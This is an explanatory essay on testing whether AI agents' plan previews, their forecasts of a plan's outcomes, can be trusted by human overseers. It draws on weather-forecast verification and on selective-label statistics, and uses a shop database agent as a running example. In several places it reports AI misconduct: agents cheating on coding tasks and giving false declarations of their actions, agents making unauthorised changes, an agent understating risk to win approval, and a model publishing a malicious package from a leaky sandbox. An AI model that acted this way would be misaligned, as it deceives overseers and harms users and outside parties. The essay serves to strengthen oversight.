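# Verifying an AI's predictions about its own plans before overseers rely on them

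## What a plan preview is and what makes a forecast good

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on other software. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and changes records, and some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo. One safeguard is a plan preview, in which the agent states, before it acts, what its proposed plan will do and how likely each outcome is. The overseer is the person or body that reads the preview and then approves, changes or refuses the plan. Testing can show whether an overseer can rely on previews. Meteorologists have worked on a similar question about weather forecasts for more than a century. They compare large sets of forecasts with the weather that followed, and they call this verification.

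An invented example will serve throughout. An online shop uses an agent to maintain its database: the agent rebuilds indexes, moves tables, clears out old records and installs updates. Before trusting it, the shop has the agent write previews for 2,000 plans, runs the plans and records what happens. Of the 2,000, 1,400 succeed, 40 cause an outage and none destroys data permanently. For one plan, which splits a large table of orders in two, the agent gives this preview:

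| Outcome | Agent's prediction |
|---|---|
| The plan succeeds | probability 0.90 |
| Outage longer than five minutes | probability 0.06 |
| Permanent data loss | probability 0.0001 |
| Running time | 25 to 70 minutes, with probability 0.90 |

An outage risk of 0.06 is three times the usual rate for this agent's plans, so the overseer might move the work to the middle of the night or ask for a version that copies the table first. She can use the predicted running time to choose a long enough quiet period. But if plans like this one really cause outages 30% of the time, she might approve it for midday because the forecast was too low, and the shop could stop taking orders. If the agent instead overstates the danger, she delays harmless work, and after enough false alarms she stops reading the previews.

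A preview can also cover mistakes that the overseer can't see in the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a wrong argument in a command. The probability of an outage should include the chance of such errors, whoever reads the plan. The survey also notes that if the agent has already done something irreversible when it asks for approval, the overseer is only being notified and no longer has control.

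### Where the proposal comes from

The idea that an AI should forecast its effects and check with people before acting is older than today's agents. An early version appears on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its page *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work) that carries out human orders of limited scope and can question its user before and during a task. In the discussion beneath the page, at the end of 2015, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched what is essentially a plan preview, an AI that "describes plans and probable consequences that are subject to further human checking". A companion page, *Safe plan identification and verification*, treats this check as part of the problem. The AI must find an acceptable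 plan, and the user must be able to establish, by asking further questions, that it is acceptable.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that this would take too much human effort. People would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, and to decide well they would need advice from AI systems that in turn needed decisions from people. He described an alternative in which the AI consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have answered. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that somebody who has not seen the previous 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently. The amount of human effort required is still a problem. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accepts that continuous human oversight of every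 agent workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions like deleting a database.

Seth Herd calls his version of the proposal "do what I mean and check" in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). He compares the AI to a good employee who, when first told to prepare a report, repeats back which report is wanted, from what sources and by when. If told to open a European division, the employee consults the boss before making commitments, because each possible plan has different side effects. The AI would likewise run internal reviews to predict consequences and would check before doing anything consequential. In the comments on an earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, Herd had suggested that the AI check whenever its estimate of the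 consequences passes a threshold that the user has set. This safeguard depends heavily on the AI's prediction, because an AI that underestimates the consequences would not check.

In the short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed that an AI seek human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. It slows things down, so there would be pressure to drop it, and regulators might stretch it to protect jobs that AI could do.

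All of these proposals assume that the AI's account of the consequences is useful. Herd wrote a year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), that having an AGI predict the outcomes of major requests would not be foolproof, but would be useful "in proportion to that AGI's capability for prediction". So somebody has to measure that capability, and a general impression that the system is usually right is not enough. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes the danger as a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the AI is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user has stopped checking. This might happen when the AI is right 99% of the time, although the stakes call for 99.999999%.

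Recent studies of users point to the same need on a smaller scale. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners grant permissions to agents. It concluded that tools should make the consequences and reversibility of actions clearer, and cautioned that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent, and recommended a visual preview before any irreversible or externally visible action. It also described adapting previews to the wide and unpredictable range of things such agents do as an open challenge.

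### Three questions to keep apart

An overseer reading a preview may want to know whether the plan is good, whether the prediction is accurate, and whether the AI is reporting what it believes. A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. If the agent gives a plan a 0.40 chance of an outage, and 40% of such plans do cause one, the prediction is accurate but the plan is bad. A safe plan can come with a useless preview. And an agent may state a probability of 0.01 in good faith that is too low because it has overlooked a nightly backup job that locks the table.

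Verification tests whether an agent's forecasts are accurate. It bears on honesty only when dishonesty makes the forecasts less accurate. Suppose an agent estimates the chance of an outage at 0.20 but reports 0.02 because low numbers win approval. The test record would show outages happening more often than the agent stated, but an honest mistake would produce the same record, so the test can't establish the cause of the error. An agent that reported honestly during testing and falsely in use would pass, so incentives to predict falsely need separate safeguards.

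An accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) studied how language-model agents respond to fabricated evidence about matters that no one can know. The agents' stated probabilities moved by 3 points, while their decisions moved by 48. An audit of only the probabilities would have missed nearly all of the effect. Good forecasts in a plan preview are therefore a reason to trust the forecasts, but the overseer still has to judge the plan.

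### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), a paper on weather forecasting, distinguishes three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit decision makers gain by using the forecast.

All three criteria apply to previews. A preview is consistent if the agent states the probability it actually holds, has quality if the predicted outcomes occur about as often as stated, and has value if the overseer decides better with it than without it. The criteria do not cover whether the plan itself is good. Weather forecasting has no need for such a criterion because forecasters do not choose the weather, but an agent proposes the plan whose effects it predicts.

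A forecast's quality and value can differ widely. *Forecast verification*, the online guide of the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always correct and helps hardly anyone. The same is true of the database agent's prediction that a read-only query will destroy no data. The guide also describes the reverse case, in which a model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate that forecast as poor, but a forecaster who has to warn the public may find it very useful.

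Murphy added that consistency directly affects both quality and value, and that value does not rise in step with quality. Value may even fall while a single measure of quality improves. For example, the shop's agent might become slightly better at predicting hundreds of routine index rebuilds but much worse at predicting the few plans that threaten an outage. Its average score could then rise while its previews became less useful to the overseer.

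### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary describes quality, and the 2,000 plans are enough to explain it.

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs across all plans of a given kind. Here, it is 70% for success and 2% for an outage.

A reference forecast is the simple forecast that a preview has to beat. Weather services often use climatology, the long-run average for the place and season. For the database agent, the natural choice is to forecast the base rate, a 0.70 probability of success, for every plan.

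Skill is the improvement in accuracy over the reference forecast. An agent that predicted "no outage" for every plan would be right 1,960 times out of 2,000, or 98% of the time, but it would have no skill because its prediction ignores the plan. JWGFVR likewise notes that some weather forecasts are more accurate only because the weather was easier to forecast.

Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the agent is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the plans it gives a 0.90 chance of success will succeed.

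Sharpness is how close a forecast's probabilities are to 0 or 1, or how narrow its ranges are. A predicted running time of "30 to 40 minutes" is sharper than "ten minutes to four hours". Sharpness depends only on the forecast, not on the outcome, so a very sharp forecast can be wrong.

Resolution is how well the forecasts sort plans into groups whose actual outcomes differ. If plans with a stated outage risk of 0.10 cause outages far more often than plans with a stated risk of 0.01, the forecasts have resolution, even if neither number is right.

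These properties combine in ways that are easy to get wrong. Suppose the 2,000 plans fall into two halves, an easy thousand of which 950 succeed and a hard thousand of which 450 succeed. Four agents might forecast success as follows:

| Stated probability of success | Calibration | Resolution | Sharpness | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every plan | good | none | low | none |
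| 0.95 for easy plans, 0.45 for hard ones | good | yes | high for easy plans only | positive |
| 0.60 for easy plans, 0.50 for hard ones | poor | yes | low | none |
| 0.99 for every plan | poor | none | high | negative |

The agent that states 0.70 every time is perfectly calibrated but tells the overseer nothing about any particular plan, so calibration alone is a weak reason for trust. The agent that states 0.60 and 0.50 can tell easy plans from hard ones, but its probabilities are so far off that its Brier score, a common measure of squared error, is exactly what it would get by always stating the base rate. An overseer who kept records could correct these forecasts by reading 0.60 as 0.95 and 0.50 as 0.45. No such correction would help with the first agent, because it gives every plan the same probability. *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, from the Developmental Testbed Center (DTC),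 a US centre for testing weather models, warns that one or two attributes are usually too few to understand how good a forecast is, and that a change that improves one may worsen another.

### Is there a standard?

WMO has verification standards for operational weather forecasting centres, and the working group advises on them. There appears to be no published standard for plan previews as of December 2026. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its stated aims do not include verifying what agents predict about their own plans. The summary of IMDA's framework recommends testing agents before deployment for execution accuracy, policy adherence and tool use, all of which concern what the agent does rather than what it forecasts.

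The closest thing to a plan preview is a research protocol in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). The agent attaches a confidence from 0 to 100 to every action, and each score is compared with whether the whole task eventually succeeds. The paper uses eventual success because a long task has many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct. A plan preview needs the same kind of target, but it also has to cover harms and side effects, and the agent has to give it before the first action.

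*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no test beforehand can be enough, because nobody can list every action sequence and failure of a flexible agent in advance. People must therefore assess the agent's operations as it runs. This is a good reason to want a new prediction for each plan. The argument applies just as much to tests of those predictions, because a test samples only some plans and its results have to be applied to others.

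Anyone who wants to verify plan previews today therefore has to assemble a procedure from three fields. Forecasting provides the scores and the practice of comparing forecasts against a simple reference, statistics the methods for small samples and rare events, and agent research the test environments and the first measurements of how well agents predict.

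## Writing predictions that can be checked

Suppose the database agent proposes to delete old orders and gives this preview: "The clean-up should free plenty of space. Minor disruption is possible, but it will not affect important data." Hardly any outcome could show this preview to be wrong. The agent could defend "minor disruption is possible" whether the shop went down for an hour or nothing happened.

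*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on forecasting how well and how safely AI systems will perform, starts from measurable outcomes, which it calls validity indicators. The forecaster must also specify how far ahead the prediction reaches, whether it covers one case or a batch, and whether it is made before or after the system has run. A plan preview always covers one plan and is made before the run, so the agent has to state the measurable outcome and the time span in each prediction.

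### Rewriting a preview

The prediction "minor disruption is possible" is too vague to check, since disruption could mean slow pages, failed logins or a closed shop. Sales matter most to the shop, so the agent defines the event as "customers cannot place orders". It sets a threshold of more than five minutes because a few failed orders are routine. Every shop has an outage eventually, so the prediction also needs a time limit, here from the plan's first command to 24 hours after its last. The agent then replaces "possible" with a probability of 0.04.

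Someone must also be able to decide afterwards whether the event happened. The shop's monitor places a test order every minute, and six failures in a row count as an outage. The rule should cover awkward cases in advance. If the monitor breaks, the payment log is used instead, and an outage counts whatever its cause.

Finally, the agent files the prediction before the first command, with the time and the exact version of the plan, in a place where it can't edit the entry. If the overseer changes the plan, the agent has to write a new preview, because the old one was about a different plan. The other two phrases need the same treatment:

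| Vague wording | Checkable prediction | Probability | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free plenty of space" | At least 40 GB more free disk space one hour after the last command | 0.90 | Disk readings before and after |
| "minor disruption is possible" | Customers cannot place orders for more than five minutes, up to 24 hours after the last command | 0.04 | Six failed test orders in a row |
| "will not affect important data" | At least one order less than two years old is missing when the plan ends | 0.002 | Comparison with a copy from before the plan |

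A prediction must be specific enough to check, even if the record of it is secure. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built software that refuses to run a coding agent's command until the agent has declared a reason and a type of action, such as collecting information or making a lasting change. The software then records the declaration and the observed file changes in a journal that the agent cannot alter. The researchers gave two models programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, and the models cheated in 49 runs. Comparing the declared type with the file changes exposed a false declaration in only 3 of those runs. Most of the cheating went through file-editing tools, whose edits the software automatically labels "change", and that label fits honest and dishonest edits alike. The free-text reasons revealed the cheating in 44 runs, but people had to read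 them to detect it.

### Consequences the preview leaves out

Even if all three predictions in the table are right, the overseer could still miss the consequence that matters. The clean-up might set off a trigger (a rule that the database runs automatically when a record changes) that emails thousands of former customers to tell them the shop has cancelled their orders. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case. An application approves marking an invoice as paid, and the database makes the change and reports success, but a trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved.

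Agents often make extra changes while completing a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking for clarification counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%. The agents wrote no previews, so the study doesn't show how many of the unauthorised changes they would have failed to predict. Still, a preview that predicted only success would have been correct for every run that achieved the user's goal, including those with unauthorised changes.

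One remedy is a fixed checklist of harms, such as an outage, permanent data loss, exposure of personal data or an unintended message to customers. The agent must give a probability for every harm on the list for every plan, so it can't skip an awkward item, and the shop can count how often each harm occurs across all plans. But the checklist contains only the harms its writers thought of. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes planning software with the same limitation. Designers store an action's expected effects as pairs of names and values, and a monitor compares them with the actual state after the action. The monitor checks only the effects that the designers chose as most important.

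A catch-all item covers some of this gap. The agent states the probability that the plan will cause "any significant change not listed", where "significant" might mean any change to a table the preview does not name or any message sent outside the company. The overseer then has an estimate of the risk from unlisted changes, but still doesn't know what to look for. An agent could leave almost nothing for this item to cover by listing hundreds of unlikely changes, so the shop should cap the length of the list.

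Agents may give "anything else" too low a probability. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) recounts an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky in which people judged death by murder more probable when the question split it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that the excess grows with the number of parts. If agents share this habit, they will underrate "anything else" compared with the harms listed separately on the checklist. The shop could test for this by asking for a single catch-all probability in some previews and a breakdown in others. It would not be enough to check that the probabilities of "some unlisted change" and "no unlisted change" add up to 1, because people's estimates for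 such pairs do so on average.

The third remedy is an independent comparison of the system before and after the plan is carried out. Any change that the comparison finds but the preview didn't list is an omitted consequence. *EvoUndo* (2026), which concerns agents that modify their own supporting software, tested this on 300 modifications with deliberately incomplete declarations of their effects and 300 with complete ones. Snapshots and a trace of the run revealed the missing effect in all 300 incomplete cases and raised no false alarms in the complete ones. However, the method covers only the parts of the system that its designers modelled, and misses outside processes and some network activity.

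Zhang and colleagues deal with this limit by checking, before the run, every route through which an operation could leave a lasting change. Their software starts only if it can observe or block each one. It then classifies the result as exact, diverged or, if the evidence is incomplete, indeterminate. In tests on three database tasks, they used hidden triggers to add, remove or alter results. The comparison rejected all 27 faulty runs. A rule that inspected only the commands could not have detected the faults, because the commands were unchanged.

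Even a complete comparison of the database misses some harm, such as a query that sends customers' addresses to the wrong person but changes no rows. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases where merely reading something has consequences the agent cannot undo, and notes that recent tests of side effects treat reads as, at worst, wasted calls. The comparison also comes too late to warn the overseer, unless the shop first runs the plan on a copy. It therefore works best alongside the checklist and the catch-all item, by providing the outcomes the shop uses to score both.

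### What counts as truth

System logs are the easiest evidence to collect, but they mostly record requests. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audited the state-changing requests in more than 5,800 agent runs on business software, and notes that such an audit shows what the agent sent and what the platform replied, but not what the system finally contained. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead compares the final database, field by field, with a correct end state for each of 507 cases, which also reveals duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. It adds other checks for requirements that a database cannot show. The agent should not supply any of the evidence itself, because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, letting an agent report its own outcome would reduce the check to "self-attestation".

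A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, lets the shop run plans that would be too dangerous to run on the real one. But the isolation can fail, and tools that are supposed to leave everything unchanged can still make changes. *ETAS* (2026) collects several cases. An option meant only to show proposed changes modified the files, and a "read-only" code review created an image outside the project. In a security test, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it was in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package that affected outside users.

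Another weakness of a copy of the shop's database is that no customers use it. A plan that locks the orders table for ten minutes would therefore cause no outage on the copy. Unless the shop replays realistic traffic against the copy, the recorded results will understate the risk, and an agent that correctly predicts outages will look too pessimistic.

Some outcomes need human judges, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that human assessment can add randomness. In the *EPISTEME* experiment, two raters decided separately whether each declared reason disclosed the cheating, without knowing which model had written it. They agreed on 46 of 49 cases, or 94%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.72. Nearly all the reasons disclosed the cheating, so raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 78% of the time.

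Harm is rare in most tests of plans, so even small judging errors matter. Suppose judges recognise all 40 outages among the 2,000 plans but wrongly label 1% of the other 1,960 as outages. That adds about 20 false outages, so about a third of the recorded outages never happened. The recorded rate rises from 2% to 3%, and a perfectly calibrated agent appears to understate the danger.

Judges should work without seeing the forecast, which might sway them, and a third judge can settle disagreements. The shop should also keep the original split votes. If judges keep disagreeing about one item, the problem is probably its wording, and it needs a sharper threshold.

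Delayed effects are harder to handle. Deleting old orders might break the monthly invoice run three weeks later, after the 24-hour window has closed. A longer window would catch this, but it would also delay the results and include more unrelated problems. The shop could instead ask the AI for a separate prediction about the next run of each scheduled job. In a sandbox, the shop can move the clock forward and run those jobs immediately.

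An outcome is unknown until the prediction's time window closes, and recording it as harmless before then would make the agent's plans look safer than they are. The same applies to cases that the evidence can't settle, such as a payment request whose reply was lost. The simplest way to handle unresolved cases is to compute the scores twice, once counting them all as harmful and once counting them all as harmless, and see whether the conclusion changes.

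### What will happen, or what the plan will change

The outage prediction above counts any outage in the window, even one caused by a power cut. Counting every outage makes the prediction easy to check, but the overseer also needs to know how much of the risk comes from the plan. If the chance of an outage would be 0.01 without the clean-up, a forecast of 0.04 means the plan adds 0.03. If the disk is about to fill up and the risk without the clean-up is 0.30, the same forecast is a strong reason to approve.

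The difference a single plan makes can't be checked directly, because the shop either runs the clean-up tonight or doesn't, and sees only that outcome. One solution is for the agent to give two probabilities for the same window, one if the plan runs and one if it waits. During the test, the shop randomly chooses which plans to run at once and which to hold until the window closes. It then scores the first forecast on the plans that ran and the second on those held back. Because the choice is random, the shop can also estimate the plans' average effect. If outages follow 2% of the plans that run and 0.5% of those held back, running the plans causes about 15 extra outages per thousand. In a sandbox, the shop can see both outcomes by running two identical copies of the system, one with the plan and one without.

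Attribution is easier for changes to records. Zhang and colleagues lock the relevant tables before reading their initial state and tag each write with the operation that caused it, which keeps other users' changes out of the comparison. An outage caused by heavy traffic and the plan's extra load together can't be tagged this way. Paired forecasts are therefore most useful for harms that also occur without the plan. The two ways of asking give nearly the same number for permanent data loss, because it almost never happens by itself.

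### Two systems that predict checkable outcomes

Researchers have built several world models that predict the state an agent's action will lead to. Two of them show in detail how to decide whether a prediction is correct.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what happens when a machine-learning program runs. The model reads the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. Before the run, it produces a record with four fields: the type of any error, the text the program will print, the validation score (the program's own measure of how well its model performs) and whether the program will write its results file. The training data were 497,056 logged runs, of which 52% crashed and 7% ran out of time or stopped early.

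The test used 1,700 new programs, 100 for each of 17 tasks that also appeared in training. The table compares the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger language model not trained on these logs, and with copying the record of the most similar training program.

| Field | Rule for a match | MLE-World | DeepSeek | Copied record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output | judged equivalent | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
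| Type of error | identical | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
| Cause of a crash | judged equivalent | 76.4% | 48.2% | 14.0% |
| Validation score | within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

The last row shows why a prediction should be compared with a simple reference. MLE-World beat DeepSeek by almost 60 points on the validation score, but beat a copied record by only 22 points.

Two crash reports match only if they would lead a programmer to the same repair, so a report of a missing column called "age" does not match one of a missing column called "target". For successful runs, the main result in the printed output may differ by up to 15%. Another language model applied these rules, and it agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 cases that Ko and colleagues had set aside before developing its instructions.

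The model did best on outcomes that can be read from the code. It identified every syntax error, but recognised only 62% of the runs that timed out or stopped early. On three tasks absent from training, its accuracy on printed output fell to 53.3%, against 42.1% for DeepSeek. The test also left out some of the difficulties of real use. The researchers removed runs that failed because of the test machinery, such as network faults, although an overseer would want a warning of those too. They also tested only programs that appeared once in the data, which excluded any known to have ended differently on different runs.

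MLE-World also attaches a confidence to each record, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted type of error. Predictions with higher confidence matched the real run more often. An agent that skipped real runs when confidence was high cut running time by 30% to 40%, with broadly similar results. It still ran every program that seemed to be a new best.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains the acting model itself to predict the next state after each proposed action. It uses two simulated settings, household chores described in text and customer service with software tools. The researchers check each prediction with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In the household setting, a prediction counts as correct when 1 − cos(*E*(*ŝ*), *E*(*s*)) is below 0.2, where *ŝ* is the predicted state, *s*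 is the actual state and *E* is the embedding. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

On 512 unseen cases per setting, accuracy by this kind of measure rose after training from 16.8% to 76.2% for chores and from 18.9% to 73.8% for customer service. Because training had rewarded the same measure, the researchers also asked two people to judge 400 predictions without knowing whether they came from before or after training. The judges accepted a prediction only if it contained everything critical to the task. Their agreement on a trial set of 25, measured by kappa, was 0.83. By their standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% for chores and from 13% to 61% for customer service. These were large improvements, but the final figures were 9 and 13 points lower than the automatic ones.

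A plausible prediction can mislead. In one published example, a model had to put a knife on a side table and predicted that a countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The counter did hold spoons, forks and bottles, but its only knives were butter knives, which the simulation lists as a different object. Using a language model as the judge worked worse. It gave full marks to a prediction that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1", which is true whatever the counter holds.

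Embeddings also handle structured data poorly, because one missing or wrong field barely changes the embedding. The researchers therefore used ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences, for replies from software tools. They also replaced the values in those replies with descriptions of their format, to stop the model from memorising the database. As a result, the model learned to predict that a reply would contain a customer number but not whose number it would be, which an overseer would need to know before approving a deletion.

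## Choosing which plans to test

The easiest test would use plans that the agent has already carried out, but this leaves out the plans that the overseer refused. Suppose the database agent has worked for a year under an overseer who used its previews to decide which plans to run. The shop's operating log contains every preview and the outcome of every plan that ran. If the overseer refused every plan with a stated outage risk above 0.20, nobody knows how many of those plans would have caused an outage, because the log would be the same whether it was 3% or 30% of them.

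### What an operating log leaves out

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome used to check a prediction, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which of them exist. In the paper's example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail. Anyone checking a prediction that the defendant will fail to return to court can do so only if the judge releases the defendant.

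D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a microlending company. When loan officers made a loan that the software would have refused, repayment records showed which was right. But when the officers turned down someone the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Similarly, the shop's log can show whether a stricter rule would have prevented outages, but not whether a more lenient one would have been safe.

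Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. Doctors order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients whose first test was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%. But if the same cancer rates hold for people who had no biopsy, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, and the real hit rate is about 57%.

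An agent's log tends to err in the opposite direction, because a warning makes it less likely that the plan will run. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 plans and the overseer refuses most of those that come with a warning:

| | Proposed | Run | Outages in the log | Outages if every plan had run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| No warning | 900 | 900 | 5 | 5 |

In the log, the agent warned of only 2 of 7 outages (29%). Had every plan run, it would have warned of 20 of 25 (80%). The log also leaves out most of the false alarms, since it includes only 8 of the 80 harmless plans that had a warning. Outages that were prevented because someone heeded a warning don't appear in the log, so a person who judged the previews by it might stop heeding the warnings.

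This kind of selection need not bias an estimate of calibration. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that how often patients with a given test result have the disease can be estimated without bias if the decision to verify depends only on that result. Similarly, if the overseer looked only at the stated probability, the plans she approved at 0.06 would be typical of all plans at 0.06. But she also reads the plans, and if she refuses those that touch the payments table, the ones she approves will be safer than average and a well-calibrated agent will seem too pessimistic.

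Selection on such extra information can reverse a prediction. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) whether a patient would need a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination. Among these patients, the models ranked a patient who needed treatment above one who did not about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among untested patients, the models' ranking of who would suffer a serious cardiac event within 30 days was right only 38% to 48% of the time. Some of the drop may come from using a different outcome, since the researchers could not observe blocked arteries in patients nobody had examined. But their simulation produced the same failure with a single outcome. Doctors send a patient with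 a normal ECG for the examination only if something else alarms them, so among tested patients a normal ECG can accompany a high risk.

The equivalent for the shop would be an overseer who approves an alarming plan only when she knows something reassuring, for example that a supplier has already tried it elsewhere. In her log, plans with high stated risks would tend to have good outcomes. An agent trained on that log could learn that alarming plans are safe.

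### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to run a random sample of the refused plans in a sandbox. If the shop runs 25 of the 100 plans that drew a warning and 5 cause outages, each of those 5 represents four outages among the 100, which gives the correct total of 20. The sample could easily contain 3 or 7 outages instead, which would put the estimated hit rate at 71% or 85%, still far closer to the truth than the log's 29%.

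The estimate is much less stable when the shop runs only a small share of a group of plans that rarely cause outages. In the scan example, the corrected hit rate rises from 77% to 87% if the biopsies of people with normal scans find one cancer instead of two. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. The true score for ranking patients was 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the corrected estimates mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. So if the overseer refuses many plans that carry no warning, the shop has to run a large share of those too.

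Reweighting is meant to avoid the need for new runs. If the overseer approves a fifth of the plans of some kind, each one that ran counts five times, to represent itself and four that did not run. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses such weights to estimate how a new decision rule would have performed. For this to work, the log must record everything that influenced both the approval and the outcome, and every kind of plan must have had some chance of running. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is rarely reasonable to assume every kind had a chance, because people decide some cases the same way every time.

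Agents are often deliberately prevented from carrying out some plans. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common kind of approval gate that blocks dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. Plans that the gate always blocks produce no outcomes to weight, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

Without random runs, the shop can still put limits on the outage rate a rule would have produced. Suppose the rule is that every plan with a stated outage risk below 0.05 runs automatically. Of last year's plans, 900 meet that rule. The overseer approved 860 of them, and 6 caused outages. She refused the other 40, so the rule would have led to at least 6 outages and at most 46, or between 0.7% and 5.1% of the 900 plans. D'Amour explains a more general version of this calculation by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which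 the uncertainty depends on how many cases the person refused but the AI would have accepted. A shop with several overseers can narrow the range by assigning plans to them at random and starting from the most lenient overseer's log, which has the fewest missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues also use differences between decision makers in their method.

The shop also has to test a refused plan on the system as it was when the agent proposed it. A clean-up proposed in March may be harmless in June because another plan has since moved the table. The shop should therefore save a snapshot of the system with each proposal and restore it before the test.

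Snapshots also help researchers learn what an agent would do after a refusal. It may try something else, which can't be seen in a log where every step went ahead. *agent-risk* (2026) tested two approval gates that let the agent try again after a block. It started from 7,200 runs in which nothing was blocked, with the sandbox saved before every step that a monitor had scored as risky. The researchers then ran only the continuations that each gate would have caused. They approved one gate and declined the other, the same decisions they reached by testing with the gates in place, but with 15% as many agent calls. If they had assumed that the agent gives up after a block, they would have approved both gates. The method slightly understated harm, by 0.001 to 0.008 in the four comparisons.

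### The optimizer's curse

Even a perfect random sample of plans can be the wrong test, because an agent typically considers several plans and proposes to the overseer the one it rates highest.

Suppose an agent has ten candidate plans, each with a true success rate of 70%. Its estimates are unbiased but scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and it picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the preview will show a success rate of about 85% on average, while the plan will succeed 70% of the time. The preview would overstate the success rate by about 6 points on average with two candidates, and by about 12 with five.

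James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It weakens when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the curse weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought.

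Errors that all the candidates share do not add to the winner's excess. If the agent overrates all ten plans equally because it has forgotten the nightly backup, the mistake doesn't affect which plan wins. If three quarters of the error variance were shared, the winner's average excess would fall from 15 points to about 8. The shared error would still make the preview wrong, but by the same amount however many candidates there were.

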